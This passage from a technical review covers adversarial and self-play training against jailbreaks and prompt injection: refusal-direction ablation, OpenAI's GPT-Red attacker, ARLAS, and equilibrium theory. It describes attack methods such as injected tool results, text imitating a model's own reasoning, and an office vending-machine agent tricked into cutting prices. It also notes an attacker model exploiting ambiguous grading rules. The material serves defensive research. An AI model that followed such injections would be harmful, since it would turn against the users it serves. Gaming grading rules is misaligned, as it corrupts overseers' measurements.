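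Recognising harm and deciding to refuse may be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In such cases, Yu and colleagues may be wrong to describe attacks as making harmful requests look harmless to the model. A defence could instead train the model to act on the harmfulness signal that remains.

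These findings contradict the strong form of ReFAT's premise, that every jailbreak works by removing one direction and that ablating it is close to the worst case. They are consistent with a weaker form, that ablating one direction approximates many attacks with little compute. Models trained against this ablation resist GCG and PAIR better than models trained only to refuse. None of these studies tested a ReFAT model against the other directions in a refusal cone, so we don't know how much protection carries over to them.

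### Ablating at random, and how training moves the direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describe DeepRefusal, which ablates the direction at random places. Each layer is eligible with probability $p$, and within an eligible layer each token is affected with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, the ablation therefore hits about a quarter of all positions, and the model has to recover its refusal from whatever remains. DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The results on Llama 3 8B depend strongly on $p$:

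| $p$ | ASR, GCG suffixes | ASR, ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Robustness to ablation appears suddenly between 0.3 and 0.5, while resistance to GCG improves more gradually. Beyond 0.5, over-refusal rises quickly with almost no further gain in safety.

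DeepRefusal computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed for every layer. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, ablation succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% in their main results for the fixed direction. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Yet ablation succeeded only 10.4% of the time against Yu and colleagues' own Llama model, which was also trained with recomputed directions. Xie and colleagues' run may also have had another problem, because prefilling succeeded against it 76.2% of the time, even though training on partial harmful answers had reduced that rate to 0.4% in two other versions. Their result is a reason to try a fixed direction, but it doesn't show that recomputing is a mistake.

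The fixed direction didn't work equally well for every model and attack. Ablation still succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama 2, and an attack that disguises requests as code succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral.

Later fine-tuning can also change the layer at which the refusal direction is easiest to find, but the original direction can still be useful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) studied a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data. Writing the original model's direction into the weights at the new layer cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%.

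Latent training also has a less welcome effect, which is to concentrate the model's representation of refusal in fewer directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared a latent-trained Llama 2 with the original and with a version trained against embedding attacks. Two components explained about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations in the latent-trained model, compared with about 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained one. The researchers had expected the disturbances to spread refusal over more directions.

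That concentration makes refusal easier to remove. When the researchers ablated each model's own refusal direction, the embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of harmful requests, the original model 20.4% and the latent-trained model 16.9%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but the embedding-trained model was clearly harder to break. Ablating the latent-trained model's direction was also the most effective attack on all three models, so an attacker with access to that model's weights could use its direction against the other two.

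## Training at the scale of a production model

An attacker can rarely change a deployed agent's activations but can often put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a code repository. OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to find attacks that use such text. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also from OpenAI, had tried something similar on a smaller scale, training attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo.

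GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and they describe this as the largest safety training run ever documented. They mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay honest and keep following instructions.

### What the attacker can change and see

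GPT-Red can change one tool response, or a small set of ordinary files, while the defender works on a task. For example, it can replace one search result or alter a downloaded market report, but it can't edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions to the defender. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where the attack will go. Some environments limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool's normal output.

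Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. It writes a draft to a file, and a tool inserts the draft into the task and runs the defender from that point. The tool can return a record of what the defender did, feedback from judge models, and the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. In one published transcript, GPT-Red wrote a script that ran five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the other worked once, and GPT-Red submitted one of the four.

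Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because the attacker never sees the defender's weights. But a real outsider would rarely see token probabilities or a full record of the agent's actions, so GPT-Red has better information than most real attackers. However, a real attacker might be able to plant text in several places at once.

An attacker does better by testing drafts one after another than by making the same number of independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues showed this with a frozen model as the attacker, on tasks where a message is meant to override higher-priority instructions. The advantage was largest when the attacker could make many queries.

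### The training loop

Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The developer samples an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. The developer picks the place where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to delete a directory.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The developer discards the test runs.
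4. Code and language models check that the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The developer inserts the attack, and the defender resumes its task from that point.
6. The developer scores the attacker on whether it achieved its goal and the defender on whether it completed the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI built most of the environments from tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities, including web research, email, function calling and coding. The attacks therefore cover many of the same kinds of tasks as the agent's normal work. In some environments, the attacker can submit only an image, such as an advertisement on a web page. The validity checks don't catch everything, since the attacker also learned to exploit ambiguous grading rules.

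The rewards in step 6 are usually asymmetric. With invented rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt-injection task might work like this:

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the injection and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the injection | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the injection but fails the task | 0 | 0 |

The third row makes the game asymmetric. The attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the defender, and the defender gains nothing by stopping work. In the environments for direct injections, where code checks whether the defender followed a rule, the rewards are often symmetric.

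GPT-Red's training gives each attempt its own reward and makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. It uses no preference pairs, unlike AdvGame's DPO version, which learns from a judge's choice between two outputs. Individual rewards suit agents because code can often check the outcome directly, such as whether the agent sent a secret key to an outside address, so nobody has to decide which of two long transcripts is better. The jailbreak environments still depend on a judgement of how harmful the answer is.

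The attacker trains against many defenders because, when it trained against only one, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe the defenders both as models that train alongside the attacker and as a suite of past models up to GPT-5.5. The run probably began with copies of the past models and kept training them, but the paper is not entirely clear on this.

### How OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6

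In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI explains that it finished training this attacker before using it to write prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6, the model it deployed. GPT-5.6 was trained on these attacks during reinforcement learning, alongside its other tasks, but was not GPT-Red's opponent in self-play.

The deployed model's training was closer to one round of SEAS than to AdvGame. GPT-5.6 learned from an attacker with frozen weights, GPT-Red, which never trained against GPT-5.6 and could adapt to it only by querying it during tests. GPT-5.6's results against GPT-Red therefore don't show how well it would resist GPT-Red's successor. In SEAS, the first repaired defender resisted the old attacker far better than it resisted the next attacker.

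GPT-Red is a separate model that OpenAI uses only internally, so GPT-5.6's users don't get a model trained to write injections. That was the main worry about using one model for both roles.

OpenAI used attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red to train models before GPT-5.6, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper but GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-5.1 came before both, so it serves as the baseline without self-play attacks.

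### Self-play compared with frozen attackers

Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller, controlled experiment to test whether the attacker needs to learn. They trained a small GPT-5 model as the defender against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model instructed to attack, the same kind of frozen model that could also test its drafts, and an attacker trained through self-play. They measured resistance to direct injections in evaluations that the defender had not trained on. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust final defender.

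This is good evidence that a learning attacker helps, and it fits AdvGame's smaller but real gain from letting the attacker improve. But the experiment covered only direct injections, so it is weaker evidence about agents that read hostile web pages. The defender also trained alongside the attacker, which is not how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6.

Separate evidence suggests that self-play made GPT-Red a strong attacker. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Part of that gap comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing, and did much better when it could query the defender, though still worse than GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may also find kinds of attack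 that GPT-Red does not find.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents, order an expensive product to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### How well GPT-5.6 resisted attacks

GPT-5.6's scores vary a good deal from test to test, mostly because some tests contain only attacks that had already proved strong:

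| Test | Who or what wrote the attacks | Share GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red | over 50%, up to 89% |
| Held-out red-teaming exercise | GPT-Red, testing drafts on GPT-5.6 | over 96% |
| Public competition attacks | Humans | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
| Imitations of the defender's own reasoning | A specialised trained attacker | 95.9% |
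| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 99.95% |

The first row reports the most demanding test. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from every domain and all of agentic coding. Resistance rose above 50% on every held-out set, so the training carried over to harder attacks and new kinds of work. Even on the held-out set with the highest resistance, about one attack in nine still succeeded.

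In the red-teaming exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. An attacker who can retry would do better. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 46% of the time, although real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. OpenAI also ran the exercise without the deployed model's extra safeguards, and those safeguards should make real attacks harder.

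The largest improvement was against text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, which can lead the model to treat an attacker's instruction as its own plan. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, compared with 95.9% for GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this class of attack, so OpenAI knew about it well before GPT-5.6. The two models also differ in many ways besides their training against attacks. The comparison shows that OpenAI largely fixed a serious weakness, but not how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red.

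A model can also resist injections by refusing more often or using its tools less. OpenAI checked for this with tests of general ability and its own over-refusal tasks, and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected. An outside test of over-refusal would be more convincing.

Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had less training on attacks through images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. GPT-5.6's results are therefore mainly evidence about text-based prompt injection.

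### Training an agent against every past attacker

GPT-Red's training sets one attacker against many defenders. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARLAS, a method from Google, Google DeepMind and the University of Texas at Austin that instead trains one agent against many attackers. It aims to stop the agent from forgetting how to resist old attacks once the attacker switches to new ones.

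The agent carries out small tasks on simulated web pages, and its instructions contain invented private details such as a password. At each step, the attacker writes an injection, which goes into the page at a random line, and the agent chooses an action. The rewards arrive at the end:

| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private details | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
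| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

Wang and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, but the rewards in the last row add up to −2. That row stops the attacker from winning by getting the agent stuck. It also means the agent loses as much for a harmless failure as for leaking a password.

ARLAS gives the agent the same reward, −1, for leaking and for failing harmlessly. It trains with GRPO, comparing rewards across 16 attempts at the same task. If the agent leaks in eight attempts and fails harmlessly in the other eight, all 16 rewards are equal and it learns nothing from that task, while the attacker learns which injections caused the leaks. Penalising leaks more heavily than harmless failures would give the agent a difference to learn from.

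Neither the attacker nor the agent could do much at first, so training began with imitation. Larger models played both roles in 10,000 episodes, and the attacker and the agent each learned from the episodes in which their side succeeded. In each episode of reinforcement learning, the agent faced an attacker drawn at random from all those saved so far. The attacker always faced the newest agent, so it had to look for attacks that still worked.

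Drawing opponents evenly from all attackers so far means the agent trains far more against old attackers than new ones. Over 15 iterations, it spends the equivalent of $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{15} \approx 3.3$ iterations on the first attacker and only a fifteenth of an iteration on the last. This guards against forgetting but gives the agent little practice against the attacks that are currently hardest for it.

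On web tasks that the agent had not trained on, every fixed attacker did worse as the agent trained, while further training of the attacker made every fixed agent leak more often. The attacker improved faster than the agent, so when both came from the same stage of training, attacks succeeded more often in later stages, as they did in SEAS after the first round.

The comparison with frozen attackers gave a different result from OpenAI's. An agent trained against a frozen attacker, with a critic suggesting revisions to failed attacks, did about as well as one trained against only the latest version of a learning attacker. ARLAS beat both on the web tasks, which suggests that letting the attacker learn helped little here unless the agent also faced earlier versions of the attacker.

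The results on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark for agent security, are less clear. The table shows Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google:

| Training | ASR | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Task training only | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Frozen attacker with critic | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| Latest attacker only | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| SPAG | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |

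ARLAS lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the rate fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a population of attackers is critical to generalisation, but SPAG, an earlier adversarial training method that they adapted for agents, matched ARLAS on Gemma without one.

Wang and colleagues also found that ARLAS's attacks became more varied during training, as measured by the average difference between attacks pooled from every attacker up to a given point. This average could rise even if each attacker wrote almost the same injection every time, as long as that injection differed from those of earlier attackers. The pooled variety is what matters for the agent, which faces all of these attackers, but it doesn't show that the latest attacker is exploring widely.

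A simpler weakness is that the leak detector only looks for word-for-word copies of the private details in the agent's tool calls. It would miss a password that the agent had encoded, so the attacker isn't rewarded for causing that kind of leak and the agent isn't trained to prevent it.

### What the large AI companies report

OpenAI has continued to use trained attackers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the model's training against prompt injection as a larger version of the GPT-Red approach. Resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, so about one-eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%, so that test can measure almost no further progress.

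OpenAI also reports results from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions. Its benchmark estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for Anthropic's models on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark from July 2026:

| Model | ASR within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
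| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |

The two companies may have used different attacks or settings, so a gap of a few points between them means little. OpenAI's two figures are easier to compare, and they show a large improvement in one generation. The results also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. At Astra's internal failure rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 3.1% of the time, compared with 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark.

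Anthropic's low figures don't show whether self-play is the best method, because a benchmark score doesn't show how a company trained its model. Anthropic also uses two safeguards outside the model, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder reports that in 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these safeguards and never with them. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded less often against the smaller Sonnet 5, at 0.93%.

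OpenAI likewise uses automated attacks to test and improve both its models and its safeguards. For GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent processor-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. That is about 900 times as many processor-hours as an AdvGame run, although the AdvGame run was on faster processors. OpenAI used the jailbreaks it found to widen the coverage of its safeguards against cyber abuse.

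By September, OpenAI was also testing two of the areas in which GPT-Red had trained less. Half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In a separate multi-turn test, attackers also not used in training adapted to Astra's answers, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt the attacker was allowed. OpenAI reports improvements over earlier models on both kinds of test.

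Those improvements did not fully carry over to the next release, so each new model needs its own test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card for the two models, where the company reports regressions in jailbreak resistance. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests.

Google's ARLAS and Meta's AdvGame are research projects on small open models, so their results aren't evidence of how either company trains its products. Paulus and colleagues describe the attacker on Meta's AdvGame page as a general red-teaming agent that developers could use to probe other models.

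Preference-based training also remains competitive as a defence against prompt injection. *SecPO*, from October 2026, combines a preference loss with adversarial training. The most successful of three adaptive attacks succeeded against its model 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model hardened against prompt injection.

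## Whether the training settles or goes in circles

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Reaching an equilibrium is useful only if the defender is safe there. Liu and colleagues prove that it is in a simplified version of their game, but no one has proved that training a language model reaches such an equilibrium.

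### The equilibrium theorem

In Liu and colleagues' simplified game, an attacker $\rho$ sends a prompt $x$ and a defender $\pi$ replies with $\pi(x)$. The reward $r$ is −1 if the reward model classifies the reply as unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it classifies the reply as safe. The defender tries to raise the average reward $V(\rho,\pi)$ and the attacker tries to lower it.

**Theorem.** If $(\rho^*,\pi^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then $r(x,\pi^*(x)) \ge 0$ for every prompt $x$.

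Suppose, for contradiction, that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $x_0$. An attacker who always sends $x_0$ would limit the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker can't gain by switching to that strategy, so $V(\rho^*,\pi^*) \le -1$. But a defender that refuses everything scores at least 0 against any attacker, so the equilibrium defender could gain by switching to refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

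The theorem implies that a single unsafe reply to any prompt the attacker is allowed to write shows that the two sides are not at an equilibrium of this game. WildGuard still classified 48.9% of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-7B as successful after Self-RedTeam training, so that run had not reached an equilibrium.

Several of the proof's assumptions are less secure than they look. The proof requires refusals to score at least zero and every unsafe reply to score below zero. Self-RedTeam's actual reward breaks the second condition when WildGuard mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, because a harmful answer then scores exactly 0 if the reward amounts are equal. A defender could therefore give that answer at equilibrium without contradicting the proof.

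Liu and colleagues require, among other limits on the allowed strategies, that the defender not refuse benign requests. They write that the theorem still applies verbatim, but its proof relies on a defender that always refuses, which this requirement excludes. The proof can be repaired if some allowed defender is safe on every prompt and also answers the harmless ones, which is roughly what the training is supposed to produce.

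The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but a language model samples its replies. For a sampling defender, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If a safe, helpful answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores -1, a defender could give each half the time and average 0. An attacker that can already keep the defender's average reward at 0 with other prompts gains nothing by sending this one, so the harmful answers could remain at equilibrium.

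*MAGIC* (2026), the two-model method on which DACE builds, uses a stricter condition, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender's reply to be the best one for every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out the half-harmful defender. In training, however, *MAGIC* freezes the attacker and updates the defender on the prompts that attacker writes, so the defender is still not trained on the rest.

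The equilibrium defender may still not be useful, because a defender that refuses everything satisfies the theorem. Such a defender can even be part of an equilibrium if the attacker sends only harmful requests for which no reply scores better than a refusal, since neither side then gains by changing. The benign seeds are meant to prevent this outcome, but the theorem doesn't involve them.

### What the KL penalty does to the guarantee

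The theorem's payoff also leaves out the KL penalty, which every one of these methods uses in practice. With the penalty, the always-refusing defender no longer scores at least zero, because it pays for moving away from the reference model. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in the derivation of DPO. With a reward of −1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal, this gives

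$$\frac{\pi(\text{comply})}{\pi(\text{refuse})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{comply})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refuse})}\; e^{-1/\beta}$$

If the reference model complies with some harmful prompt 30% of the time, the best defender at $\beta = 1$ still complies 13.6% of the time. Its score, including the penalty, is −0.21, compared with −0.36 for refusing every time. Stronger jailbreaks leave more behind:

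| Reference model complies | Best defender complies, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.6% | 0.002% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 0.04% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 4.3% | almost 0 |

Self-RedTeam sets $\beta$ to 0.01. With rewards of about this size, the penalty would be harmless at the optimum, so it can't explain why attacks succeed a fifth to half of the time. More likely, training stopped short of the optimum, or what the defender learned on its attacker's prompts didn't carry over to the test prompts.

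Liu and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. They argue that fixing either player "nullifies the safety guarantee", but joint training provides that guarantee only if it reaches the equilibrium.

### AdvGame's uniqueness argument

Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium. For a given seed $s$, label $c$ and rewrite $x$, the defender's objective is its expected reward minus a KL penalty. If the defender can set its reply to each input separately, as in a lookup table, that objective is strongly concave: it curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak. The peak doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends $x$, so there is one best defender, $\pi^*(\cdot \mid c,s,x)$, whatever the attacker does. Given that defender, the attacker's objective also has a single peak for each seed.

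If this described the real game, training could hardly go in circles, because the defender would have a fixed target and the attacker would only decide which prompts the defender is trained on.

But the real defender sees only the rewrite, so its best guess about whether a request is harmful depends on where the attacker's prompts come from. Suppose that the same rewrite comes from harmful seeds a share $q$ of the time and from benign seeds otherwise. The defender earns 1 for deflecting the harmful version or complying with the benign one, and 0 for a mistake. Complying then earns $1-q$ on average and deflecting earns $q$. If the reference model is evenly split and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best defender complies with probability $\sigma\big((1-2q)/0.1\big)$:

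| Share of harmful seeds behind the rewrite | Best defender complies |
|---|---|
| 40% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 12% |

A modest change in the attacker's mix of harmful and benign seeds reverses the defender's best reply. The attacker does better by sending more harmful seeds through this rewrite while the defender mostly complies, and more benign ones once the defender mostly deflects. An equilibrium may still exist, and may even be unique, but the published argument no longer proves this.

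AdvGame's faithfulness rules partly defend the argument. If one rewrite were faithful to both a benign and a harmful seed, any answer to the benign seed would also answer the rewrite, and therefore the harmful seed, so the benign seed would hardly be benign. The same rewrite can therefore pass as faithful to both seeds only if the judge makes a mistake or a seed is wrongly labelled.

Near-overlap between harmful and benign prompts is harder to rule out than exact overlap. An update that makes the defender refuse one fictional scenario will usually make it more likely to refuse others, so the mix of harmful and benign prompts affects its replies even when no two prompts are identical.

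### A patching game with no resting point

A small invented game shows how training can go round for ever. There are two kinds of attack, and the defender can guard well against only one at a time. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR):

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 10% | 60% |
| Defender guards B | 50% | 20% |

Suppose the two sides take turns, each switching to its best reply to the other. While the defender guards A, the attacker uses B and succeeds 60% of the time. The defender switches to guarding B, which cuts the success rate to 20%. The attacker then switches to A, which raises it to 50%, and the defender goes back to guarding A, which cuts it to 10%. The attacker returns to B, and the sequence repeats.

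The equilibrium needs both sides to randomise. If the attacker uses A with probability $p$ and the defender guards A with probability $g$, the ASR is

$$0.35 - 0.8\,(p - 0.5)(g - 0.375)$$

The second term is zero at $g = 0.375$ whatever the attacker does, and at $p = 0.5$ whatever the defender does. So the defender guards A 37.5% of the time, the attacker splits its attacks evenly, and the value of the game is 35%.

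Exploitability measures how far a fixed defender is from this. It is the ASR of the best possible attack on that defender, minus the equilibrium value:

| Defender | Best attack | ASR | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guards A | B | 60% | 25 points |
| Always guards B | A | 50% | 15 points |
| Guards A half the time | B | 40% | 5 points |
| Guards A 37.5% of the time | either | 35% | 0 |

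A developer who tracked only the current attacker's success rate would see 60%, 20%, 50% and 10% in turn, and would probably stop at 10%. The defender at that point always guards A and is the most exploitable of the four.

Ma and colleagues use a version of exploitability called NashConv, which adds up both players' possible gains. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls the equivalent quantity the duality gap. NashConv is zero at an exact equilibrium. When the developer in this example stops at 10%, the attacker could gain 50 points by switching to B and the defender has nothing to gain, so NashConv is 50 points.

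The patching game deliberately makes a pessimistic assumption, that a model loses its resistance to A when it learns to resist B. If a real model could resist both, the cycle would end. Training goes in circles only if guarding against every attack has some drawback, such as forgetting old attacks or refusing too many harmless requests. Diao and colleagues tested every SEAS attacker against every defender and found little sign of forgetting over three rounds.

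Equilibrium is also a poor safety target in a game like this one. If the defender randomises independently at each attempt, each attack succeeds 35% of the time, so an attacker who tries ten times has a 98.7% chance of succeeding at least once. Self-RedTeam's theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes that a perfectly safe reply exists for every prompt.

### Training against past opponents

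In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player chooses its best reply to the average of the opponent's play so far. In zero-sum games with a finite number of moves, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium, but their current strategies need not. In the patching game, the defender still guards either A or B in each round (except when the two are tied), so its exploitability in that round is 15 or 25 points, however long the game lasts.

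To use the average strategy, a developer would have to keep all the old defenders. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that storing past policies is a serious burden when each one is a large language model.

Ma and colleagues' population method, a version of policy-space response oracles, builds a table of opponents and solves it at each stage. In the patching game, it could start with a defender that guards A and an attacker that uses A. The attacker's best reply adds B to the table, the defender's best reply to B adds guarding B, and solving the completed table gives the 37.5% mixture. With language models, the possible strategies are practically endless, and reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best reply at each stage.

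Google's ARLAS uses fictitious play on only one side. Its agent trains against past attackers, but its attacker faces only the newest agent, so the convergence result doesn't apply. DACE's pool of past attacks is similarly one-sided. Yu and colleagues added it because they expect deep reinforcement learning to drift from the equilibrium path, with the attacker repeating a few kinds of attack and the defender forgetting how to resist earlier ones. They present the pool as a way to steer training back, but they don't prove that training converges.

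### Nash-MD and moving averages

Munos and colleagues wanted the final policy itself to converge, so that nobody has to store earlier ones. They study a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a preference model picks the winner. Preferences can go in circles here too. In one example, reply 2 beats reply 1, reply 3 beats reply 2, and reply 1 beats reply 3, each two-thirds of the time. No single reply is best, and the equilibrium policy gives each of the three the same probability.

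Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains each new policy against a blend of the current policy and the reference model:

$$\pi_t^{\alpha}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; P(\pi \succ \pi_t^{\alpha}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t^{\alpha})$$

If the current policy complies with a request 1% of the time, the reference model complies 30% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the blend complies 6.2% of the time. The opponent therefore always stays closer to the reference model than the policy in training does. Munos and colleagues prove that, for policies in the form of a lookup table, the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) reaches the same rate with a related algorithm that also avoids mixing all the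 earlier policies.

Rescaling the blend requires a sum over every possible reply, so AdvGame uses a moving average of the weights instead. The average differs from the blend in two ways.

Averaging weights is different from averaging behaviour. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and guards A with probability $\sigma(w)$. If it switches evenly between $w = 0$ and $w = 8$, it guards A 75% of the time, but with the average weight, 4, it guards A 98% of the time.

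The reference model's share of the moving average also shrinks over time. If the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, the starting weights make up only 0.6% of it after 100 steps. In Nash-MD's blend, the reference model's share stays fixed.

AdvGame's game also differs from the one in the proof. In Munos and colleagues' game, both players have the same task and one's gain is the other's loss, whereas AdvGame's attacker and defender have different tasks and their rewards don't sum to zero. AdvGame's derivation also requires training each side against the other's equilibrium strategy. Paulus and colleagues don't have those strategies, so they use the current ones as their best guess.

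The averaging clearly helped AdvGame's DPO version but hurt the GRPO version. The convergence proofs don't cover either algorithm in this setting, so they don't predict these results. Results varied little across the small set of decay rates that Paulus and colleagues tried, which suggests that having some lag matters more than its exact length.

### Stronger penalties and optimistic steps

A KL penalty holds a model near its starting point and makes each player's best reply change gradually. Without the penalty, the best reply jumps from one attack to another. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from that of the original game.

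The patching game shows both effects. Suppose that each player's reference strategy is an even split, and that both players pay a penalty for leaving it. The last column of the table gives the largest step towards its best reply that each player can take per round, with both moving at once, if they are to settle near the equilibrium:

| Penalty weight | Defender guards A at equilibrium | Exploitability in the original game | Largest step that settles |
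|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 4.8 points | the whole way |
| 0.1 | 40.0% | 1.0 point | 42% of the way |
| 0.01 | 37.5% | 0.01 points | 0.5% of the way |

At a weight of 0.1 the game has a unique equilibrium, but players who take turns giving exact best replies never reach it. The defender ends up alternating between guarding A 97% of the time and 2% of the time. Even a valid proof that the equilibrium is unique would therefore not show that training converges. Such swings are more likely when each player trains for a long time before the other's turn.

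*Magnetic Preference Optimization* offers a way to avoid the trade-off by solving the penalised game repeatedly, each time using the previous solution as the new reference policy. In theory, these solutions approach the equilibrium of the original game. SEAS also replaces its reference models after every round, but it doesn't solve each game first.

In optimistic methods, each player updates in anticipation of the opponent's next move. The extragradient method, which gives EGPO its name, does this by having both players take a trial step, compute the update they would make from there, and then apply that update from where they began.

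In the patching game, when both players take plain gradient steps of size 0.125 at the same time, they end up 64% further from the equilibrium after 100 steps. With extragradient steps of the same size, they end up 39% closer. Both figures assume that the players start close enough to the equilibrium that no probability reaches 0 or 1. Plain steps fail because each player responds to the other's previous strategy, so the pair spirals outwards.

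AdvGame's attacker is optimistic only in a looser sense. It compares rewrites by the defender's better reply, which is a rule for choosing training data, whereas the proofs about optimistic algorithms concern how the players update their strategies.

Most of these results assume lookup-table policies. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that when online IPO trains a parametrised policy, the last policy converges with high probability. This is the closest result to practice, because AdvGame has an IPO version, but it concerns two policies answering the same prompt, with no attacker to write the prompts. Munos and colleagues describe their neural-network algorithms only as inspired by the proven ones, and they tested them on summarising text.

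### The dispute over GRPO

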